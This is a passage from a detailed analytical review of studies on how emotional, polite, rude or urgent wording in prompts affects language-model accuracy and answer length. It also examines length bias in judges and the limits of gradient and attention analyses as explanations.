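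Meincke and colleagues also emphasise large swings on individual questions, of up to 36 points in the threats experiment. Much of that could be noise. For a question the model gets right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 answers has a standard error of about 14 points, so some 36-point gaps would appear by chance among thousands of comparisons. The politeness experiment is better evidence because it used 100 answers per question. One wording beat the other by 61 points on one question and lost by 63 on another, and these gaps are far too large to be chance. Small changes in wording therefore do change answers to individual questions, but the changes nearly cancel over the whole test, and nothing suggests that politeness, rather than the exact words, caused them.

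### Feelings with no request attached

Zhao and colleagues came closest to testing emotion alone. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a sentence of five to eight words in the user's voice, expressing happiness, surprise, fear, sadness, disgust or anger, such as "I feel like crying over this mess." They allowed rude sentences but told GPT-4o to avoid instructive words and anything that would change the question or help to answer it. They then put the sentence before the question and tested Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six benchmarks covering school mathematics (GSM8K), mixed hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard), medicine (MedQA), reading comprehension (BoolQ), common sense (OpenBookQA) and social situations (SocialIQA).

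Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Scores barely moved on mathematics and medicine, tended to fall slightly on OpenBookQA, and sometimes dropped on BIG-Bench Hard for particular emotions. SocialIQA scores varied most, but no emotion raised them consistently, and an emotion that raised one model's score could lower another's.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context interacts with questions about intentions and feelings. A simpler possibility is that the added sentence changes the content of these questions. If a question asks how a character will react to an event, a line such as "I can't believe this" may read as part of the scene. It would then be misleading evidence about the answer, even if it added no emphasis and had no emotional effect on the model.

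Stronger wording made little difference. The prompts for the medical questions had three levels of intensity for each emotion, such as "I am angry", "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry". Accuracy fell slightly on average as the wording got stronger, but some combinations of model and emotion stayed flat or recovered. The comparison with the graduate students' sentences also tests intensity to some extent, because the students wrote milder sentences than GPT-4o did. For the same question, a student wrote "I'm frustrated by this ethical dilemma in medical practice" and GPT-4o wrote "I am absolutely furious about this situation!" The two sets gave similar results, which is further evidence that intensity matters little, although the test was too small to detect a difference of a point or two.

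Placement could explain why these results are weaker than the 2023 ones, since Li and colleagues put their sentences at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a fourth model, GPT-OSS. The table shows the mean change over the six emotions, in percentage points, calculated from their published accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy without emotion | Sentence before the question | In the middle | After the question | Question paraphrased |
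|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.97 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.00 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −3.6 |
| Qwen3 | 93.93 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | −3.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 |

For the first three models, no emotion in any of the three positions changed the score by more than 0.9 points. GSM8K's test set has about 1,300 questions, so a score near 95% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is larger than most of the changes. Only GPT-OSS lost accuracy fairly steadily.

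The salience explanation predicts this result for feelings expressed without requests. The support is weak, though, because these models already answer about 95% of the GSM8K questions correctly, which leaves little room for any sentence to help. The placement result is also less informative than it looks. If emphasis works by marking an instruction, position should matter when the emotional sentence is closer to one instruction than to others, but a GSM8K question contains no such set of instructions.

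If emotional wording is only emphasis, an angry sentence should work as well as an encouraging one. Patel, Liang and colleagues tested this with prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, 17 written by people and 415 by GPT-4o mini. On factual questions, human-written encouragement raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.93 and joy raised it from 0.91 to 0.926, while anger and insecurity barely changed it. These results are weak evidence against the emphasis explanation, because the score without any emotional text ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 across their eight comparisons, a wider spread than the largest gain. They also ran no significance tests, and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the prompts, answered them and judged many of the answers.

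The change in tone was larger. When GPT-4o mini compared its own responses to prompts with and without an emotional sentence, it judged the response to the emotional prompt more positive 73% of the time for model-generated encouragement on mathematics and 22% of the time for model-generated insecurity on poems, where 50% would mean no difference. Emphasis doesn't explain why the direction of the change depends on the emotion. But human-written encouragement made responses to poems less positive (39%), even though Patel and colleagues conclude that positive prompts increase sycophancy.

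Toxicity scores fell for all four emotions, including anger. The paper describes the score as GPT-4o mini's rating of each prompt with and without the added sentence, so the extra text may simply have diluted the toxic part.

### Emotional words inside the question

The largest losses in the GSM8K table are in the last column, where the question is paraphrased. Zhao and colleagues attribute these losses to the paraphrasing, but the table has no unemotional paraphrase for comparison.

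Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) supplied that control in *TEMPER*. They trained a small model to rewrite problems in six emotional tones without changing the numbers or relationships, checked the results, and kept 5,400 rewritten versions of 900 arithmetic and science problems. One problem describes Elvis driving west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, and asks how far he is from home. In the disgusted version, the hours are "revolting" and the speed is "pathetic". Qwen-2.5-3B answered the original correctly (54 miles) but gave 234 for the disgusted version, the total distance he drove.

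On GSM8K, the twelve open models averaged 78.6% on the original problems and 73.5% on the emotional ones. The average for the six commercial models fell from 96.5% to 94.2%. Neutral paraphrases of about the same length as the emotional versions changed accuracy by about 1 point, in no consistent direction. Rewriting the emotional problems in a neutral tone recovered most of the loss for the open models (77.4%) and about a third of it for the commercial ones (95.0%).

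The paraphrases aren't quite a matched control for the emotional versions. For each problem, Dokme and colleagues picked the valid emotional version that differed most from the original, while the paraphrases mostly added bland words such as "standard" and kept the sentence order. The emotional versions may therefore differ more from the original for reasons unrelated to emotion. But archaic and bureaucratic versions, which change the style a great deal, didn't reduce accuracy, so unusual wording is an unlikely cause of the lower accuracy.

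Another of their controls suggests that vivid content alone may account for a good part of the effect. Problems containing gross details but no emotion words lost roughly 3.5 points, while the disgusted versions lost 6.4 on average, the most of any emotion. Dokme and colleagues conclude that emotionally loaded content distracts the model from the numbers. A judge model attributed 30% of the failures on emotional versions to such distraction. They compare this with 4.5% of failures on the original problems, but the fairer comparison is with the 13.8% on neutral paraphrases.

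The two studies differ on which emotion lowers scores most. In the paraphrased questions from Zhao and colleagues, surprise had by far the largest mean loss, at 7.4 points, compared with about 3.2 for fear and disgust. In TEMPER's GSM8K results, surprise lowered scores by 2.5 points, and fear and disgust lowered them by 6.1 each. If the emotion itself caused the loss, the order should be similar in both studies, so the details of the rewriting probably matter a lot.

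The salience explanation can account for these losses if the emotional words drew the model towards the wrong part of the text. "Revolting" modifies the hours, while the career sentence refers to the whole task, so the difference is reasonable. But anyone who uses emphasis to explain both gains and losses has to specify beforehand which part of the prompt the sentence will emphasise. One result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that emotional words act like instructions. When Dokme and colleagues told eight models to ignore emotional language, the loss shrank for two, stayed the same for one and grew for five.

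### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues argue that the near-zero averages hide a usable signal, because different questions may benefit from different emotions. Their method, EmotionRL, trains a small network to choose one of the six emotions for each question. During training, they run the language model on every question with each emotion and record whether the answer is correct, as a reward r of 1 or 0. The target weight for emotion k is

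w(k) = exp(r(k) − r̄) / Σ exp(r(j) − r̄)

where r̄ is the mean reward over the six emotions and the sum runs over all six. If only one emotion leads to a correct answer, it gets a weight of 0.35 and the others get 0.13 each. If all six succeed or all six fail, each gets a sixth and the question teaches the network nothing about which emotion to prefer. The network then learns to predict these weights from a numerical summary of the question, and at test time the language model gets the emotion with the highest predicted weight.

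On five benchmarks with training data, this did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, and often better. The gains over using no emotion were modest.

Beating the average is easy, since a selector could do it by always choosing the same good emotion. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS scored 94.90% with happy sentences before the question and 93.71% on average over the six emotions, so always choosing happiness would have gained 1.2 points. A better baseline is the best fixed emotion, chosen on the training questions.

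Choosing among neutral paraphrases might improve accuracy as much as choosing among emotional ones. Suppose a model is on the edge of a correct answer for 10% of questions, and any wording, emotional or not, has a 50% chance of producing it. With six versions, a perfect selector would find a successful one for 98% of those questions and raise overall accuracy by nearly 5 points over a single wording. A selector that picked a successful version 60% of the time would gain 1 point. The large swings between "Please" and "I order you" show that such sensitivity to wording exists. If a selector can predict from the question which emotional wording will succeed, it may be able to do the same for neutral wordings.

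Nobody appears to have trained EmotionRL's selector on six unemotional paraphrases, with the same questions and the same number of runs, and compared the gains. EmotionRL's gain would show an effect specific to emotion only if it were larger than the gain from the paraphrases.

### The controls that would settle it

None of these experiments compares an emotional sentence with capital letters or a repeated instruction, which would be the simplest test of whether emphasis explains the effect. A decisive experiment would include at least the following conditions, each in the same position in the prompt.

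| Added text | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | | The baseline |
| A neutral sentence of equal length | "This is the next task on my list." | Mere extra text |
| A plain request | "Check your work before answering." | A disguised instruction |
| Plain emphasis | The original instruction repeated or in capitals | Emphasis without feeling |
| Importance without feeling | "This task has the highest priority." | Stakes |
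| Feeling without importance | "I'm feeling very nervous today." | Emotion |
| The emotional stimulus | "This is very important to my career." | The full effect |

If the plain request and the career sentence beat the neutral sentence by the same amount, there is no reason to attribute the improvement to emotion. If the nervous sentence also helps, that would count against the salience explanation, because the sentence contains no request or emphasis. Each condition needs perhaps ten different wordings, since a single sentence can have its own quirks, as the email in the Wharton experiment did. A scrambled version of the career sentence would show whether the words alone are enough to produce the effect.

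The test also needs more questions than usual. If one prompt gets the right answer and the other the wrong one on 6% of questions, it takes about 4,700 questions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one percentage point in accuracy. That is more than three times the size of the GSM8K test set. Researchers should also keep the answer format the same across prompts, so that the emotional version doesn't also add a request for reasons or a confidence score.

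Testing whether a sentence marks an instruction as important requires a prompt with several instructions. A researcher could ask for a summary that is formal, short and free of names, and place the career sentence directly after one of those requirements, varying which one from trial to trial. If emphasis is the mechanism, the model should follow the requirement just before the sentence more often than it follows the other two.

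## Measurements of the answers: length, effort and form

Token counts can show whether emotional wording makes a model write more, but not whether the extra writing improves the result. Testing that requires comparing answers of equal length, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison for emotional wording.

Scores can also rise without the answers becoming more correct. Many human and automatic judges prefer longer answers, and some metrics give higher scores to noncommittal answers.

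### Why writing more can help

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation per token. If a model has to answer 17 × 24 + 39 immediately, it must multiply and add in the same pass. If it first writes "17 × 24 = 408", later tokens can use the 408 through attention, and the model only has to add 39. A longer answer should help much less with a question such as the capital of Australia, because the answer depends on whether the model learned the fact and there is no intermediate result to write down.

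Reasoning models can do much better when they write out a long chain of working before they answer. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to decide whether to accept a result or keep working when a deadline left no time for more work. It chose the best final action in 668 of 1,200 cases with thinking on and in 74 with it off. Raising the thinking effort from medium to high brought no detectable further gain.

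Extra reasoning steps can lower scores on short tasks. When Li and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the Instruction Induction prompts, for tasks such as forming plurals and finding antonyms, the mean score of the six models fell from 51.65 to 46.74. Longer reasoning can also use more tokens without improving accuracy on basic mathematics. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), Phi-4 scored 78.92% with about 379 tokens per answer, while its reasoning version scored 72.23% with about 6,066.

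Accuracy can rise with output length and then fall. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) attributes this to two opposing effects. As the models wrote more, their most common answer to a question was more often correct, but their individual answers also varied more.

A fair test of the explanation changes the wording of the same question and measures both length and accuracy. Comparing long answers with short ones does not test it. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), incorrect answers were longer than correct ones for nearly all the models, probably in part because hard questions lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

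### Token counts under flattery, rudeness and threats

Kumar and Dobariya (2026), in *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, ran such a test with 570 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. They put one of seven sentences or short passages before each question, with tones ranging from flattery ("Oh flawless, brilliant system") to a threat to wipe the model's environment. They also gave the models a general instruction to reason step by step, and each model answered every question ten times per tone. The table shows average output tokens and accuracy for four of the tones.

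| Model | Flattering | Neutral | Rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 291 (88.6%) | 270 (87.8%) | 223 (89.0%) | 261 (88.7%) |
| GPT-5 nano | 1,373 (86.3%) | 1,216 (86.4%) | 1,199 (86.8%) | 1,234 (86.9%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 928 (89.2%) | 800 (90.1%) | 725 (87.7%) | 942 (88.6%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1,943 (86.8%) | 1,222 (88.3%) | 1,652 (85.3%) | 1,605 (87.0%) |

Tone changed the length of answers far more than their accuracy. Across the seven tones, the shortest average answer was 13% to 44% shorter than the longest, depending on the model, while accuracy varied by less than 3 percentage points.

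The extra length didn't reliably help. If length explained the differences in accuracy, the tones with longer answers should also score higher. The correlation between length and accuracy across the seven tones, calculated from the published averages, is −0.38 for GPT-4o, −0.66 for GPT-5 nano, +0.35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −0.19 for Flash Lite. Seven tones make a weak test, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the expected positive correlation.

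Several of the prefixes contain instructions about length or speed, so it is also hard to say how much of the variation in length comes from emotion. The rude prefix prohibits "any extra text", the threatening one requires an instant answer, and the neutral one calls for "the single letter corresponding to the correct option". Answers were longer with flattery than with the neutral prefix in all four models, but the neutral prefix calls for only a letter. Answers were shorter with the threat than with flattery in three models and slightly longer in the fourth.

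Kumar and Dobariya also looked at individual answers from Flash Lite. On 25 questions, it answered correctly after the neutral prompt and wrongly after the rude one. In about 20 of these, the model took a shortcut to a plausible wrong option after the rude prompt, whereas after the neutral prompt it often checked all the options before finishing. On one physics question, the neutral answer ran to 10,358 tokens and the rude one to 435. These cases fit the effort explanation, but they include only questions where the neutral prompt did better. The 3-point accuracy gap is only 17 questions, so the rude prompt must have done better on about eight others. The neutral answers were also shorter on average.

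### Urgency in reasoning models

Urgent wording tests whether the explanation also holds in the opposite direction, since people in a hurry usually want less text. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked six models, including two reasoning models, 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now. Please give me the answer quickly!!!" Each model answered every question five times in each condition.

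The urgent sentence shortened answers by an average of 10.6% on common-sense questions, 8.4% on school mathematics and 5.5% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. Accuracy barely changed on the two easier sets, and on GPQA it rose for all six models, by 0.2 to 4.2 points. If longer answers caused the gains from emotional wording, accuracy should have fallen a little here.

The largest gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model. Its accuracy rose from 33.8% to 38.0% while its average answer shrank by less than 1%, from 5,106 tokens to 5,065, so length can hardly explain the gain. Chance might explain it, because GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. With five answers to each, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, so even the largest gain is just under two standard errors.

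Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest that urgency makes the model reason more efficiently, with fewer chances to make errors. They didn't separate the feeling of urgency from the request for a quick answer, so a plain instruction to be brief could produce the same result.

Longer reasoning may give an emotion more opportunity to influence the result. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026), Qwen3's choices in decision games changed more often under an emotional condition when its reasoning was longer. This is a correlation, and close decisions might cause both long reasoning and unstable choices. There appear to be no token counts for prompts that offer the model a tip.

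### A gain without a clear difference in length

The best evidence that emotional wording can improve an answer without lengthening it comes from an experiment in which people wrote their own emotional prompts. In *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), participants asked GPT-4o for a public statement of about 400 words from a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked for improvements in two further messages. Some had to praise the model, some to express anger and some to tell it to be ashamed, while a control group kept a neutral tone. Four raters who didn't know which group a statement came from graded its improvement from 1 to 5.

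The average grade was 3.70 after praise, 3.53 after anger, 3.32 after blame and 2.84 in the neutral group. The difference between blame and neutral was not significant. The length of GPT-4o's answers did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.119). The effect on grades remained when the researchers controlled for the length of the participants' prompts.

That result counts against a pure length explanation, but length had little room to matter because the task set a target of about 400 words and the software capped each session at 800 tokens. A difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. Because participants wrote their own messages, those who praised the model may also have asked for different improvements.

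### How to hold length fixed

Asking a model for a certain length doesn't work. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 reasoning tokens when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. A hard cap does enforce the limit, but it can cut a model off before it finishes reasoning. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, the accuracy of the reasoning version of Phi-4 fell from 72.23% to 53.48% with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy under a cap therefore partly measures how soon a model reaches an answer.

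Another option is to keep only pairs of answers with similar lengths. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) uses this method to study how thinking affects a model's ability to follow instructions, and finds that length accounts for a substantial share of the change but not all of it. The researchers call this a robustness check because matching discards the pairs in which thinking changed the length most. The same problem would arise with emotional prompts.

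A better method is to score each answer at many cut-off points, as Wang, Dravid and colleagues did for their "Okay" opening. With that opening, the base model matched the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning while using roughly half as many tokens. If length explains the effect of the career sentence, plots of accuracy against the cut-off point should follow the same curve for the career sentence and a neutral sentence, with the career sentence ahead only because its answers are longer. A higher curve for the career sentence at the same number of tokens would mean that something other than length was responsible.

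Dokme and colleagues controlled the length of their emotionally rewritten problems but not the length of the replies, so their control doesn't settle this.

### Judges that prefer longer answers

Someone has to judge answers that have no single correct form. Longer answers usually contain more information, and a person who can't verify every claim may take detail as a sign of quality. Length also affects how well people spot mistakes. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants shown an incorrect model answer reached the right conclusion between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the answer's length. When the model was right, they did best with answers of medium length.

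Post-training can pass this preference on to a model. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that trains models to revise their answers to fit a set of principles. The final answers were on average about twice as long as those from a method that gave the instructions in the prompt, although the training penalized length and told the judge not to reward it. One model, Qwen, accounted for much of the increase.

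Language models now do much of this judging, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple measure of their bias:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

A judge that picks the better answer 85% of the time when that answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter has a length bias of 25 percentage points. A judge that is equally accurate in both cases scores zero, even if it is often wrong.

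Recent studies differ on how strongly answer length biases model judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) puts the bias of all 21 judges it tested below 0.011 on its own scale, much smaller than in studies from around 2023. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three of five judges clearly preferred padded answers, Claude preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. All five usually chose the longer answer when the shorter one was incomplete. The two studies measured bias differently, and *Reliability without Validity* warns against generalising beyond its single scoring rubric. Researchers therefore have to measure a judge's length bias before they can adjust a gain in its scores for answer length.

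Correcting for length can also remove real differences in quality. *DistressBench* (2026) scores replies to people in crisis against criteria set by clinicians. Longer replies scored higher (a correlation of 0.43 within each task), and the same model scored higher on the attempts in which it wrote more (0.26). But the clinicians want replies to include content that adds length, such as a crisis line and a safety plan, so the researchers think a statistical correction for length probably overcorrects.

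### The human ratings of EmotionPrompt

In a 2023 study, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each of 30 questions twice, once with the original prompt and once with an emotional one. Ten questions came from TruthfulQA, 15 were designed to elicit biased answers, and five asked for poems or summaries. Then 106 people, mostly students, rated both answers from 1 to 5 for performance, truthfulness and responsibility. The emotional prompts improved the ratings by an average of 10.9%. Li and colleagues attribute the high variance in the results to the subjectivity of the ratings.

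They describe no control for length. The rating scale also tends to give longer answers higher scores, because the top mark for performance requires an answer "bolstered by illustrative examples". In most of the published example pairs, the emotional answer is longer. When asked whether women should handle garbage sorting because men are more careless, GPT-4 wrote 57 words with the original prompt and 114 with the emotional one. When asked whether AIDS patients deserve sympathy, it went from 75 words to about 245, including a confidence score and a numbered list of reasons, which one of the stimuli explicitly requests.

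Some answers also repeat material from the stimulus. The garbage-sorting answer praises "taking on challenges" and "overcoming obstacles", echoing the stimulus about challenges and obstacles. A poem about the moon ends with a journey of "life, love, hope, and career". Raters might like or dislike these additions, but they are not evidence of better reasoning.

The emotional prompt did worse than the original prompt on only two of the 30 questions. In one, its answer was shorter and lacked a closing summary. In the other, GPT-4 had to explain what happens to someone who eats watermelon seeds. It called them "generally safe" in response to the original prompt, but "completely safe" in response to the emotional one, where it also ruled out any harm. Li and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "This is important to my career" and "You'd better be sure" lead the model to use more definite language.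 This does little harm when a question has a settled answer, but it could mislead the user when a medical question is uncertain.

### TruthfulQA: a change of form that looks like a gain

Li and colleagues also report average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness on TruthfulQA, as scored by two fine-tuned GPT models. The table shows the percentages for each model tested.

| Model | Measure | Original prompt | Average of 11 stimuli | Best stimulus |
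|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Truthful | 75 | 80 | 87 |
| | Informative | 53 | 68 | 94 |
| Vicuna-13B | Truthful | 77 | 82 | 100 |
| | Informative | 32 | 5 | 22 |
| Flan-T5 | Truthful | 54 | 54 | 77 |
| | Informative | 42 | 38 | 48 |

The reported figures match the last column and are percentage points, not relative improvements. The best stimulus raised truthfulness by 12, 23 and 23 points, an average of 19, and changed informativeness by +41, −10 and +6 points, an average of +12. The average stimulus raised truthfulness by about 3 points and lowered informativeness by about 5.

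No single prompt achieved both of the reported gains, because the best stimulus for truthfulness was never the best for informativeness. ChatGPT scored 94% for informativeness with the confidence-score request, the prompt that made it least truthful. Flan-T5's answers were most truthful with a stimulus that made only 18% of them informative, and the stimulus that made them most informative lowered truthfulness to 46%.

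Vicuna scored 100% for truthfulness with the stimulus that asks for another look at the answer, but none of its answers was informative. Like its result with the career sentence, this score reflects a change in the form of the answers.

ChatGPT's gain in answers that were both truthful and informative looks real. With the original prompt, at most 53% of its answers can have been both, because only 53% were informative. With "Are you sure?", 87% were truthful and 67% informative, so at least 54% must have been both. Rounding could explain the one-point difference between these bounds, but the true share with "Are you sure?" is probably well above 54%. Because this stimulus is close to an ordinary request to check the answer, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of emotion.

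### What "effort" can mean for a model

People who say that emotional wording makes a model "try harder" need a measurable definition of effort. The obvious measures are the number of tokens, the number of checking steps and, for agents that act over several turns, the number of turns or tool calls (such as running a test or searching a file).

These measures don't always change together. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), higher effort settings made agents write more per turn on τ²-bench, a customer-service style benchmark, but barely changed the number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the agents took more turns. An emotional prompt could likewise increase one measure and leave the other unchanged, so a study that counts only tokens could miss an extra round of testing.

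Checking steps are harder to count than tokens. Researchers often look for words such as "wait" and "but", which tend to introduce a second look. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports an average of 106 such words per response, and argues that models can reason effectively without them and that they sometimes trap a model in repeated self-doubt. Counting "wait" measures how often a model appears to reconsider. A step should count as checking only if it tests something specific, such as by substituting a result back into an equation or going through the remaining options.

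Effort in people also means drawing on a limited capacity that they could have held back, and none of these counts measures that. A standard transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't work harder on a given token. It can only write more tokens or different ones. If an emotional sentence leads to better answers of the same length, the model must have written something more useful, and calling that "effort" doesn't explain what caused it.

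The developer's effort setting may also limit how much wording changes the output. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied how much detail the prompt gave to coding agents. Removing the section that defined when the task was finished added 20.1% more turns at low thinking effort but only 2.1% at the maximum. The success rate showed no credible change, although four of the five tasks were already at 98% or above. If emotional wording works by prompting extra reasoning, it should also matter most at low effort and very little at the maximum, where the model already reasons at length. A researcher could test this by running the career sentence and a neutral sentence at each setting.

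## Attention and gradient measurements

If emotional wording can improve an answer without making it longer, the model must be processing the prompt differently. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift of attention towards the instruction's words. They call their analysis "input attention", but they measured gradients. Attention weights and gradients are different quantities, and neither shows by itself why an answer changed.

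### How attention weights work

At each token, an attention head compares that token with every token it can draw on and gives each of them a score. It then turns the scores into weights:

α(i) = exp(e(i)) / Σ exp(e(k))

where e(i) is the score of token i and the sum runs over all the tokens in view. The weights are always positive and sum to one. The head multiplies a vector computed from each token's activations by that token's weight and adds up the results.

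Suppose an instruction has only three tokens, with invented scores of 2 for "positive", 1 for "review" and 0 for "the". Someone then adds "career", which scores 1.

| Token | Instruction alone | "Career" added, other scores unchanged | "Career" added, score of "positive" rises to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "positive" | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| "review" | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| "the" | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
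| "career" | | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Attention weights are shares of a fixed total, so an extra token takes weight from the others unless the scores change. The attention explanation therefore needs an effect like the one in the last column, where the emotional word changes how strongly another token attracts attention. Even there, the combined weight of the three instruction tokens falls from 1 to 0.90. In a real prompt, the instruction could take weight from other text, such as the movie review, so a full explanation has to specify which part of the prompt loses weight.

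A transformer repeats this calculation in every layer, usually with several heads that each have their own weights, so there is no single number for how much a model attends to a word. Researchers have to pick a layer and a head, or average over several, and the choice can change the result.

### How gradient-norm attribution works

Li and colleagues took their method from *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of how typos, synonyms and irrelevant text in a prompt affect language models. The method starts with the loss, a number that gets larger as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. For each token in the input, the researchers compute the gradient of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would change if the numbers representing that token changed slightly. They add up the gradients of the tokens that make up a word and take the length, or norm, of the resulting vector.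 Finally, they rescale the norms so that the lowest-scoring word in the input gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

score(w) = (‖g(w)‖ − min) / (max − min)

*PromptRobust* calls this "attention by gradient", but the formula contains no attention weights. The gradient depends on every computation between the input and the answer, including attention and the feed-forward networks. A change in the scores could therefore come from a shift in attention or from any other part of the network.

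Gradient norms measure how much a change in a word would change the output, not how much the word contributed to it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) calls the first sensitivity and the second saliency. Suppose a model's output is 3a + 0.5b, with a = 0 and b = 10. The output is 5, and all of it comes from b. But the gradient is 3 for a and 0.5 for b, so a ranking by gradient norm puts a first. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives 0 and 5, which are the actual contributions in this case. A norm also has no sign, so a word that pushes the model towards the wrong answer can score as high as one that pushes it towards the right answer.

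Rescaling can also distort comparisons between prompts. If three instruction words have gradient norms of 2, 3 and 5, their rescaled scores are 0, 0.33 and 1. Adding a sentence that contains a word with a norm of 0.5 changes those scores to 0.33, 0.56 and 1. Two of the words would then look darker in a shaded diagram even though their gradients hadn't changed. The effect would be smaller if the movie review already contained words with very low norms, and words would look lighter instead if the added sentence contained the word with the highest norm. So if Li and colleagues rescaled their scores this way, darker shading doesn't necessarily mean that the model relied more on a word.

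### The EmotionPrompt analysis

Li and colleagues ran the analysis on Flan-T5-Large, a 780-million-parameter model, because it was open and relatively small. The task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They scored every word in the prompt for each test item, averaged each word's scores over the items, and shaded the words by their averages.

The words of the original instruction were darker when the prompt included an emotional stimulus. Li and colleagues conclude that the stimuli enrich the model's representation of the instruction. They name seven of the eleven stimuli as the clearest cases. These include the one that only asks for a confidence score but not the career sentence, which did best on Instruction Induction. The shading therefore doesn't closely match either the emotional content of the stimuli or their success on that benchmark.

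They also found that positive words in the stimuli, such as "confidence", "sure", "success" and "achievement", had high scores. Such words supplied more than half of the total contribution on four of eight tasks and close to 70% on two. This fits poorly with the claim about the instruction. If most of the contribution comes from the added words, the simplest reading is that the model is responding to them, not that they direct it back to the task.

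Flan-T5 is also an odd model in which to look for the cause of an improvement, because its own answers barely improved. Without worked examples, the best stimulus for each task raised its mean score on Instruction Induction by 0.28 points, the smallest gain among the six models (Vicuna gained 9.58), and the average stimulus lowered it. These are averages over 24 tasks, so accuracy on the movie reviews may have risen, but the researchers didn't report that accuracy alongside the shading.

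Flan-T5's architecture also limits how far the result carries over. Its encoder lets every token draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it, so a stimulus at the end of the instruction can change the activations at the instruction's own words. The other five models have only a decoder, in which tokens cannot draw on later ones. For GPT-4 or Llama 2, the activations at "Determine whether a movie review is positive or negative" are the same whether or not the career sentence comes next. The sentence can only change how later tokens use those activations. Among the six models, a stimulus can therefore literally enrich the representation of the instruction only in Flan-T5, the one Li and colleagues measured.

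The sentiment task adds a confound, since "success" and "achievement" are themselves positive words. A model classifying sentiment should be sensitive to them, just as it is to "wonderful" in a review, and it may be treating the stimulus as part of the text to classify. If so, encouraging sentences should make it label negative reviews as positive more often, and gloomy sentences should have the opposite effect. A task with no sentiment in it, such as adding two numbers, would avoid this problem, although positive words could still score highly there for other reasons.

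The analysis doesn't link the scores to correctness either. Li and colleagues averaged over all the test items, so the shading combines reviews that the model got right with and without the stimulus, reviews it got wrong both times, and the few where the stimulus changed the answer. Only the last group can show why accuracy changed. It would be some evidence for the explanation if the instruction scored higher on items that went from wrong to right, but not on items that went from right to wrong.

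*PromptRobust* gives reasons to doubt that high scores on added words show that those words help the model. In its examples, high scores on added text often accompany mistakes. When the researchers inserted the random string "LKF0FZxMZ4", the score of "good" fell and the model misclassified the review. When they misspelled "Determine" as "Qetermine", the misspelled word's score rose, the score of "awful" fell, and the model again misclassified the review. They interpret these cases as distraction, whereas Li and colleagues, using the same method, interpret high scores on added words as help.

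Emotion isn't necessary for the helpful pattern. In one *PromptRobust* example, the meaningless phrase "and true is true" increased the scores of useful words, and the model correctly answered a question it had got wrong with the ordinary prompt. The researchers chose that example because the answer had improved. On average, adding such phrases lowered T5-large's performance by 18% relative to the original prompts.

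### The dispute over attention as explanation

Reading the attention weights would avoid some of these problems, but researchers have disagreed since 2019 about what the weights can explain. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce different predictions.

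The experiments used recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time, with a single attention layer on top. Attention weights and gradients agreed modestly. Their average rank correlation, which would be 1 if both measures ranked the words in the same order, was about 0.4 on movie-review sentences and about 0.1 on a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was around 0.65 to 0.7 on the same two datasets. A likely reason is that in a recurrent network, the activations at one word already contain information about neighbouring words before the attention layer uses them.

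Changing the attention weights also often had little effect on the prediction. In one negative review, the model put most of its attention on "waste", as a person might expect. Jain and Wallace found another set of weights, concentrated on "was", that gave the same prediction of 0.01 (where 0 is negative). Randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They conclude that presenting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is misleading.

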